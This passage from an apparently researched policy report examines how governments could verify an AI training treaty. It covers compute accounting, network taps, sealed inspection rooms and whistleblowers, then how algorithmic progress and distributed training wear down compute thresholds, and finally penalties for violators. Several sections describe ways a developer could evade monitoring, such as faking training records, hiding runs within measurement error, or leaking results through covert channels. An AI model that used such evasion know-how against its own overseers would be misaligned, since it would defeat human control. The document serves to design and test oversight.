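The calculation is accurate only if the developer's chips achieve 40% of their maximum, and chips can achieve anything from less than 1% to about 90%, depending on the task and the software. If inspectors assume 40% and the developer actually reaches 50%, it can finish a month of declared work with a fifth of the hours left over. On this site, that is enough for 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over the treaty's limit. If inspectors assume 50% instead, an honest developer that reaches only 40% will be unable to explain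 a fifth of its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a developer to improve its efficiency, though they admit that a rival government may dislike giving away technology. Inspectors could also compare the pattern of power use with what the declared work should produce.

For this reason, Baker and colleagues claim only that their methods could eventually verify the use of thousands of chips over several months. For example, 3,000 H100s would perform nearly 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, about the threshold for the EU's systemic-risk rules. Inspectors could miss a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a large data centre because it could fall within the measurement error.

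### Can a developer fake the records?

Re-running part of the training shows that one checkpoint leads to the next, but not that the developer trained the whole model as it says. A dishonest developer might combine records from different runs or construct data that produce the expected checkpoint. Baker and colleagues describe two defences that researchers have tested in a few experiments. Inspectors can require the developer to use the training data in a demonstrably random order, which makes it much harder to arrange the data to fake a result. They can also test whether each checkpoint performs especially well on the data it was just trained on, as a model in training normally does.

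The random order does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. This is a serious limitation because frontier developers now use reinforcement learning heavily. Nobody has proved that any set of tests would expose every fake.

Even an honest developer's results may not match exactly. Chips round numbers, so the order of the calculations can slightly change the result. Inspectors could allow for small differences, but a cheat could exploit those allowances. A mismatch could also come from a software bug or a faulty chip. Two governments would need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, or a technical fault could bring down the treaty.

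### A system for data centres that already exist

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how to monitor existing data centres without new kinds of chip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty, published it in June 2026. Cankaya assumes that the two governments are hostile, technically excellent and unwilling to trust each other's electronics. His design monitors the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers, which is far lighter than the traffic between the chips inside. The internal traffic could fill a one-terabyte disk in a tenth of a second.

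The servers sit in an enclosure whose only connection to the outside passes through a network tap. The tap calculates a hash of each batch of traffic and sends it to the inspecting government. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The developer keeps the data and calculates the same hashes to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.

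Later, the inspecting government picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. If the data are missing or produce a different hash, the developer fails the check. Otherwise, the computers repeat the declared work and test whether it was allowed. The set includes at least three computers, one trusted by each government and one by a third party, and it releases a verdict only if they agree.

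Random checks are efficient because the number required does not depend on the size of the data centre. Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. But 0.1% could still hide a training run that the MIRI treaty forbids. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so if each record covers the same amount of computation, 0.1% of them would cover about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks.

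A developer could in theory train a secret model inside the enclosure, but it would have to get the model out to use it elsewhere. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* builds on the same idea. It estimates how much of the servers' output can be predicted from the permitted work, because only the unpredictable part could carry results from secret work. Cankaya thinks that shielding and deliberate interference could keep any hidden channel below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a model with 100 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each would take 25 years to send. But the same channel could carry about 20 words of text a second, so the developer might be able to use a secret model without moving it.

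The design works better for running finished models than for training new ones. A few hundred chips in one small enclosure can run a model. A training run may need an enclosure around the entire cluster, or taps on the fast internal links, which are much harder to build and install.

If the devices leave doubts, an operator can cut the power to the whole monitored site, and inspectors can then confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten cite this option as one reason they consider declared sites easier to control than hidden ones. Shutting down a whole site over an ambiguous reading would be expensive, and verifying the shutdown assumes that the government still lets inspectors in.

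### Asking the staff

People can reveal a forbidden run that the devices miss. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google named 1,254 for the first Gemini models. Those lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose that developers send relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. If everyone goes, a visit does not identify anyone as a whistleblower. The inspectors could show employees parts of the developer's declaration and ask whether these match what they know. Rewards might help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator, awarded $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023.

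Interviews and whistleblower programmes could expose a hidden data centre or tampering with a network tap. Governments could start them quickly because they need no new technology. But a government could assign a secret run to a small, loyal team and watch its members closely. That team can be smaller as AI does more of the engineering.

### Inspection without exposing secrets

The main objection to these inspection methods, as to the treaty designs, is that they could be used for espionage. Repeating part of a training run requires the developer's code, data and model. Scher and colleagues rely partly on rules for inspectors' conduct, while the technical proposals try to remove the need for any inspector to see this material.

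Baker and colleagues would use a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the two sides secure against each other. The inspectors supply and operate the computers so that the developer cannot rig the test, while the developer controls the room, including its cables and the people who leave it, so that the inspectors cannot take the data. In the simplest case, the only output is a pass or a fail. Harack and colleagues would build a similar facility, but as a whole data centre that both sides have verified. Cankaya prefers a sealed room at each monitored site because secrets would never have to leave the site, even in encrypted form, though more rooms mean more places where something could leak.

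Arms control researchers have built devices of this kind for nuclear warheads. One American system, CIVET, analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. But Cankaya notes that after three decades of work, researchers have built electronics that both sides can trust for only extremely simple tasks. His design therefore gives each side its own computers and compares their answers.

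A dishonest inspecting government could still leak information by making its computer fail on purpose, because whether the computer fails reveals one bit. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults, with an investigation if there are more. He thinks even a few leaked bits could be serious in the sealed room, because the machines there work directly on the developer's secrets.

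Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the room. This cryptographic method lets a developer prove that a calculation was correct without showing the data, but it is still slow. In one demonstration, a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, needed 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. That may be fast enough to check small random samples of a model's everyday use, but frontier training requires vastly more computation.

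Military secrets are harder to protect, partly because even the location of a data centre may be sensitive. A rival could use a register of sites as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty may have to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies, and still expect that inspectors could verify rules for data centres. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, even after years of preparation. Exempting military data centres would avoid the problem but leave the same loophole as the civilian plans and laws described earlier.

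Better security also hinders verification. Baker and colleagues expect governments to discover violations partly by spying, and the measures that protect a developer's model from thieves would make it harder for a foreign intelligence agency to learn that the model exists.

### How soon, and at what cost?

In a July 2025 report, Harack and colleagues said that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. That would be mid-2030 if the effort had started at once. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, from June 2025, sounds more optimistic. It lists several things as verifiable now or soon, including how much compute developers have, where it is and how they divide it between training and running models. But these are mostly easier to check than the content of a particular run.

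Baker and colleagues give no date for the technical methods, but they expect network taps, sensors and chip features to remain open to evasion until substantial research has been done. Cankaya's design requires that governments be able to install the system in weeks or months, but many of its parts are unfinished. These judgements are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage worked on both the Baker and the Oxford papers, and Scher, who works at MIRI, also co-wrote the Oxford paper.

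The cost figures are similarly uncertain. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept monitoring only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits would be $30 million and $3 million. These are also targets, but Cankaya does give an estimate for one component. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the initial cost of taps on a data centre's outside connections below 0.01% of the cost of the site. Baker and colleagues warn that precise measurement inside the data centre might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Using one for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

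The research has received little money. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for work on guarantee processors and similar devices, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Even at the high end, the total of $14.1 million is less than the price of 500 H100s.

### What has anyone tested?

Some of the equipment is already in routine use for other purposes. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and about 100 American telecoms providers have taps for court-ordered surveillance. These examples show that taps can work reliably on busy networks, but not that they would withstand a government that owns the building and wants to deceive the inspectors.

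Tests aimed at AI have been much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in which it evaluated a model confidentially. Hausenloy and Li built an automated inspector from Anthropic's Claude that used measurements such as power and temperature to distinguish training from running a finished model. That could catch a crude false declaration, but Baker and colleagues consider such classification too coarse to verify detailed rules. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the calculations of a 4-billion-parameter model, which may help with the rounding problem, though frontier models are far larger.

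Amodo Design, a hardware firm, has compared types of network tap and begun experiments on wiping a machine's memory so that no secret work can remain there. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a tap, covers only running models, not training them. Its description also cites an Amodo progress report in which most of the 17 engineering tasks needed for a similar system had not been started or were not on track.

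None of these tests involved a realistic attempt to cheat. Cankaya lists such an experiment among those still to be done. One team would try to run undeclared work on monitored chips at a significant scale and get the results out, to test whether the monitoring system could stop them.

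## How long will control of computing power keep working?

Inspectors have a chance of catching a forbidden training run mainly because it needs thousands of chips. If the same model needed only a hundred, a developer could train it in an ordinary-looking building. Several trends are reducing the number of chips needed, so a compute threshold will work for only a limited time, though how long is very uncertain.

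### How fast a fixed threshold wears out

Researchers measure progress in AI software by comparing older and newer models that reach the same score and working out how much less training compute the newer ones needed. The savings come from better algorithms and better data, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a two- to sixfold improvement a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects more estimates, with error ranges that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

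Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and governments ban training above 10²⁴. The ban keeps that ability out of reach until the compute it needs has fallen a hundredfold:

years of protection = log 100 ÷ log (yearly improvement)

This takes 4.2 years at the threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) implies a slower rate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) a faster one, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* the fastest. The last column shows when 16 H100s running continuously for a year could produce the ability. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would leave at most that many chips unmonitored.

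| Source | Yearly improvement | 10²⁶ falls to 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23-fold | 5.7 years | 7.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

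A ban that began in January 2027 would protect against this ability until early 2031 at the threefold rate. At the slowest rate, the protection would last until autumn 2032, when chips with built-in rules might be starting to spread. At the fastest rate, it would fail in February 2028. That is less time than the IAEA's board took to refer Iran to the Security Council. Once the protection failed, the ban would still block runs above the threshold, but a developer could get the dangerous ability from a smaller run.

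The fastest estimate, MIRI's 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, is fragile. For each level, MIRI fits a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute to date. Averaging these lines with subjective weights gives 60-fold, while the median line gives 16-fold. Epoch AI warns that lines fitted to so few models can produce absurd results, including one of 30,000-fold a year.

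The slowest figure comes from experiments on small models, extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in bigger runs. Compared with an older design, the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If most progress helps bigger runs more, developers held to 10²⁴ FLOP would miss much of it, and the threshold would last longer than the usual rates imply. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were working with large runs. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods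 that suit small ones.

Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. A government that relies on a fixed threshold would be wise to plan for two years of protection rather than four.

### Cheaper chips and scattered ones

Better hardware lets more people afford the operations a model needs, though it doesn't change how many are needed. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $68,000 in 2030. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, the hardware cost of a given ability falls about 4.5-fold a year.

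Developers can also split a training run between distant sites. Normally, chips exchange results after every batch of training data. Over home internet connections, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 that way would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Newer methods compress the data that sites exchange and let each site work alone for up to 500 batches before the sites merge their results. Using eight sites instead of one reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the compute. The Oxford report on verification assumed almost no loss. With a one-third loss, eight hidden sites would do the work of about five, so a cheating developer would be slowed but not stopped.

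*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from volunteers who pool chips over the internet. The companies should be easier to control, because their sites are still big enough to find. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but Epoch AI, which published it, expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

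Volunteers are harder to regulate. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a 40-day training run on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, whose owners could join and leave at will. The run was 63% as efficient as a central H100 cluster. The model has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, so by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues' treaty would require inspectors to approve a run of that size, but home computers are far too small to be listed in the treaty's register. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, trained over the internet with open participation. It performs about as well as centrally trained models of similar scale, though the comparison is not fully controlled.

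At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that volunteer training runs used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier runs but were growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, volunteers would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips this decade. They would need far fewer chips to break a strict treaty. Folding@home, a project that borrowed people's computers to simulate proteins, had enough processing power at its peak to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is 20 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

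### China's own chips

Export controls will lose force if China learns to make enough good chips itself, but it is still a long way behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

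High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Half of Huawei's chips this year use a slower kind of memory, and another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Over that period, American sales policy may affect China's computing power more than Huawei's factories do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

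These percentages matter for a race, but a compute threshold is an absolute amount. The chips Huawei makes this year could together reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three days. One of its data centres, in Inner Mongolia, already holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That data centre could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in just over five weeks, or somewhat longer because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently. Export controls can therefore keep Chinese developers behind, but keeping them below a threshold would require enforcement by China, with some way for others to check it.

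### Abilities that the training count misses

Developers improve models after the main training run, and can also let a finished model work longer on each problem. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times more training compute. A threshold that covers only the first stage of training misses this gain. Counting later training as well captures part of the gain, but not the part that comes from longer thinking.

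Small models can also learn from the answers of larger ones, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so a rule that counts only the small model's training badly understates the compute behind it. A halt would at least cap this kind of copying, because distillation can reproduce existing abilities with less compute but cannot push the frontier forward without stronger teachers.

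A finished model is also hard to contain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a private model is hard to delete, because training leaves copies on many chips and in many checkpoints. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

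### How the window could close

In a paper MIRI published in August 2026, Barnett asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. Barnett takes the treaty by Scher and colleagues as the plan, identifies fifteen developments that would make it fail, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
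| Chips | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer thinking | Distributed training; failed limits on research | – |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive on its own | – | – |
| Politics | – | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

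Unlike a government's position on inspections, researchers' knowledge of an algorithm cannot be reversed. The developments also reinforce each other. For example, untracked chips matter more when a dangerous model needs fewer of them.

Barnett gives no date for when the window will close and argues that nobody could know it, because researchers cannot say how many untracked chips would be too many or predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. The paper therefore recommends acting early, with steps well short of a halt. Governments would track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, pay for research on monitoring and make developers report what their models can do. They would also steer small buyers towards renting computing power, so that the chips stay in large data centres.

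Not knowing when the deadline will come is a good reason for modest precautions like these, but a weaker reason for burdensome ones, since it would justify them equally well in any year.

The argument also rests on assumptions that not everyone shares. It applies to governments that want high assurance, and Barnett accepts that rules based on legal liability or company reports depend much less on tracking chips. It also assumes that today's models are safe enough to keep running. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a dangerous one. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI companies already report that AI is speeding up their research, so some current models may be close to meeting that definition. If they do meet it, the treaty would have to monitor how people use them.

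### Why large data centres may stay decisive

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for old abilities, but the newest abilities have so far come from very large training runs. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that growth continued for the 4.2 years in the example, frontier runs would be more than 800 times larger by the time the old ability needed only 10²⁴ FLOP.

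That is reassuring if the main danger is that a rival gets far ahead, but much less so if the danger is a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, because the weapon would be just as deadly in 2031. A halt would also stop the frontier from moving further ahead. Growth may slow even without a halt, because the computing power of chips sold rises only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that the top developers have grown faster by taking a larger share of the total, which cannot go on for long.

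Running AI at scale also takes hardware. A few chips can run one copy of a model, but running thousands of AI agents at once takes a data centre. A thief or a hidden laboratory could therefore do much less with a stolen model than its developer can. This advantage is shrinking too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so a limit set in H100-equivalents allows more agent work each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms also cut the cost of running a given level of performance to about a third each year.

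Research that makes small computers more useful may also require large ones. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that the biggest ones took a lot of compute to develop and test. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small experiments but failed in large ones. If this pattern holds, a cap on training would also slow the progress that makes the cap less effective over time.

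AI that does its own research could break the pattern. Tadepalli models whether such research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Because new ideas get harder to find, each doubling of total research effort must more than double both the AI labour that the chips supply and the limit on output set by tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort yields 1.07 doublings of AI labour and 3.45 doublings of the human limit. Progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

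The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it probably overstates the chance of acceleration under a strict cap. Even so, it gives governments little reason to assume that holding the number of chips fixed would stop AI progress.

### What could replace a fixed threshold?

Regulators could lower the threshold each year to match the progress of algorithms. They would learn the rate of progress only afterwards, from existing models, and the published rates in the table above differ 27-fold. The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall too. If governments divided the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents by three each year, it would reach a single chip in two and a half years. If they divided it by ten each year, it would take 14 months. After that, inspectors would have to look for individual chips and eventually for gaming computers. Barnett accepts that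 control of compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

Barnett also mentions a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would stop them from holding a large model. But Pluralis's volunteers got around a similar constraint by splitting the model across their machines.

Limits on research deal with the cause of the problem, and Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some. But they are the hardest limits to check, and interviews with researchers would reveal little if AI did most of the research. Companies and volunteer groups still publish new methods for distributed training, and a later ban could not make them secret again.

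A rule could instead depend on what a model can do. This would cover a developer that reached a dangerous ability with little compute, and the EU can already do this by designating models below its threshold. But a developer can test the finished model only after training it, and by then nobody can be sure of deleting it. Capability tests are therefore better suited to decisions about release than to a ban on training. Developers could also test at set intervals during training, if they were willing to stop when a result was worrying.

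Rules based on a developer's size, like the revenue test in California's law, do not become outdated as algorithms improve, and regulators can use company accounts to check which developers they cover. They work well for OpenAI or Google, but they would miss a military project that sells nothing and could miss a network of volunteers with no company behind it. A size test is therefore a sensible way to decide who must publish safety plans, but a poor way to stop anyone from building a particular model.

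Monitoring how people use models would cover abilities that appear after training. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests and cut off a customer, but it cannot do this for a model that people have downloaded. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that many small installations, each too small to detect, could together rival a large one. For such cases it relies on controls in the chips, which are years from wide use.

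## What would happen to a government that broke the rules?

If inspectors caught a government breaking a treaty on AI, other governments would have to decide how to respond. Nobody can collect a fine from the United States or China the way a regulator can from a company. The realistic penalties depend on which government cheated and how much others will sacrifice to stop it.

### From publicity to force

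The table lists seven responses, from mildest to most severe, with a rough judgement of how well each would work. A "chip importer" here is a country with large data centres but no advanced chip factories, such as the United Arab Emirates.

| Response | Who can impose it | Small state | Chip importer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The agency or any government | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
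| Loss of treaty benefits | The agency and its members | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Loss of chips | The United States, Taiwan and other suppliers | Strong | Strong but slow | Weak | Moderate |
| Sanctions | Large economies | Moderate | Moderate | Weak, except from China | Moderate |
| Matching withdrawal | A rival that could also race | None | None | Strong if the rival is close | Strong if the rival is close |
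| Sabotage | States with advanced cyber forces | Moderate | Moderate | Delay, with a risk of war | Delay, with a risk of war |
| Force | Major military powers | Strong | Strong | Could start a nuclear war | Could start a nuclear war |

Publicizing a violation rarely stops a determined government, but allies are more likely to join sanctions once they have seen the evidence. To share that evidence, the accuser may have to reveal how its spies obtained it.

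Withdrawing benefits is an effective penalty against countries that depend on others for chips and AI services. The United States and China build their own models, so expulsion would hurt them much less. Cutting off chip supplies also takes time to have an effect, because the offender keeps the chips it already has. An importer with 100,000 H100-equivalents could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. In theory Taiwan could cut off the United States, since TSMC makes most American AI chips, but Taiwan relies on American support against China.

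Sanctions have a mixed record. Economists led by Gary Hufbauer examined 204 uses of them between 1914 and 2000 and judged 34% at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had earlier rechecked 40 cases the group counted as successes and accepted only five. North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons under heavy sanctions. China has the most leverage against the United States. In October 2025 it announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, which many American factories need. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended those controls, and the United States suspended a rule that had widened its export blacklist.

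Matching withdrawal means that if one side stops keeping the rules, the other does too. It needs no agency or allies, and it can be partial. After Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, the United States stopped sending it data on missile locations and cancelled Russian inspectors' visas. Russia did not readmit American inspectors before the treaty expired in February 2026. For AI, the threat would work only on a government that valued its rival's restraint, and it would do little to deter one already far ahead.

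Governments that break a treaty may be punished even if it contains no penalties. Kaplow finds in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* that states that break security treaties routinely face pressure, including sanctions and military attack. But whoever imposes the punishment chooses the targets, which probably helps explain why some violators suffer much more than others. An American ally that hid a data centre could reasonably hope for gentler treatment than an enemy would get.

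### How large must a penalty be?

A penalty deters a government if:

chance of detection × cost of the penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a government and others have a 40% chance of discovering it. To deter the run, the penalty must cost the government more than $25 billion. If the government thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will impose the penalty after discovering the run, it must cost more than $50 billion.

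This assumes that the government keeps its gain even if others catch it. The penalty can be smaller if they detect the run early enough to stop it before it produces anything useful. The government can then expect to gain only 60% of $10 billion, so a penalty above $15 billion is enough if it is certain to follow detection.

Deterrence becomes much harder if the prize is superintelligence. Suppose a government values it at $100 trillion, a little less than the world's yearly output. With a 40% chance of detection, deterring that government would take a penalty above $150 trillion, about five times the yearly output of the United States, even if discovery ended the project. With a penalty of $30 trillion, about one year of American output, the chance of detection would have to exceed 77%. No plausible sanction could make up for weak inspections. Persuading a government that it could lose control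 of the system may deter it more than any sanction.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the line that governments must not cross: nobody can carry out the prohibited activity without crossing it, others can monitor it, and everyone understands where it is. Whoever would punish a violation must also be able and willing to do so, the penalty must outweigh the gain, and the government being deterred must respond to incentives. Willingness is a particular problem for AI because sanctions on the United States or China would also hurt the countries imposing them.

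### Penalties that arrive too late

A government with a decisive lead might be able to ignore any penalty, so the chance that matters is the chance of punishment before then. Suppose a cheating government needs 12 months to gain such a lead, and each month others have a 10% chance of discovering the project. If they take *L* months to respond, the chance that the penalty arrives in time is:

1 − 0.9^(12 − *L*)

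The last column of the table applies the simple condition above, in which the cheat keeps its gain.

| Time from discovery to penalty | Chance that it arrives in time | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 61% | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 47% | 2.1 |
| 9 months | 27% | 3.7 |
| 11 months | 10% | 10 |
| 12 months or more | 0% | No penalty is large enough |

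The inputs are invented, but real responses can easily fall in the last row. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not refer it to the Security Council until September 2026, and the referral was not itself a penalty.

Governments can save time by agreeing on penalties in advance, and they can also design a treaty that makes cheating slower. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty leaves AI chips in existence, so a country that defied it might build superintelligence quickly. If members instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because it would also end most safe uses of AI, and because they think monitoring can work.

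### Do treaties with penalties work better?

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to answer this in a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 statistical evaluations of treaties, according to Hoffman's summary in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders. They converted the results to a common scale, so that they could compare a change in child labour with a change in trade, and pooled the 82 higher-quality studies.

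Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

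The researchers compared four features that treaties outside trade and finance might include: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Enforcement, which meant penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's institutions, was the only feature linked to better results.

This supports putting penalties in an AI treaty, but it does not prove that they would work. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and those intentions, rather than the penalties, would then explain the treaties' effects. The study also found the largest effects when governments signed a treaty, much smaller ones when they ratified it and none when it took legal force. That does not fit easily with the result on enforcement, since a treaty's penalties normally apply only once it is in force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and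 signing a treaty may change governments' behaviour more than the legal duty does.

Inspections could still work despite the study's result on oversight. Oversight of a human rights treaty often means a committee that reads governments' reports about themselves, which is far weaker than having an inspector count chips. The study also excluded treaties between only two countries, so it did not cover the American and Soviet missile treaties, the closest precedents for inspections between the United States and China. It found signs that treaties negotiated by fewer countries worked better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text to get everyone to agree. That favours starting with the few countries that have frontier developers.

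### Honest mistakes and shallow promises

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that governments keep most of their treaties most of the time, and that most breaches are not deliberate. A treaty's wording may be ambiguous, or a government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or need years to adapt. They therefore favoured open reporting, technical help and procedures for settling disagreements. They thought sanctions were expensive and seldom worked.

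An AI treaty would produce breaches of this kind. Two governments might count the same training run differently, or a poor country might fail to find every cluster of 17 chips in its territory within 120 days. Bombing that country, or even cutting off its chip supply, would be far out of proportion to the breach.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance may only show that treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. Governments gain nothing by cheating on a treaty that requires nothing new, so they will comply even if there is no penalty. A deeper treaty makes cheating more rewarding, so it needs stronger penalties.

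CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* summarises a similar argument from critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In their view, most members joined because they had little intention of building a bomb, so the treaty did more to identify states already willing to go without one than to restrain states that wanted one.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom have a better argument than Chayes and Chayes about a ban on frontier training. Leading developers published safety policies before the law required it, so a treaty requiring such policies would be shallow, and compliance would probably be excellent. A ban would require the United States and China to give up what they would otherwise race to build, so good compliance with the shallow treaty would be little evidence that governments would obey a ban. Chayes and Chayes are more useful on procedure, because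 a treaty with severe penalties needs a quick way to recognise an honest mistake.

### What the superintelligence treaty would allow

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a member that suspects another of a breach first notifies it and the Executive Council. The suspect must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days, half the time allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the council can order technical studies or a challenge inspection. Even if the council ordered an inspection immediately, inspectors might not enter until the sixth day. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could have finished a run of 10²⁴ FLOP by then.

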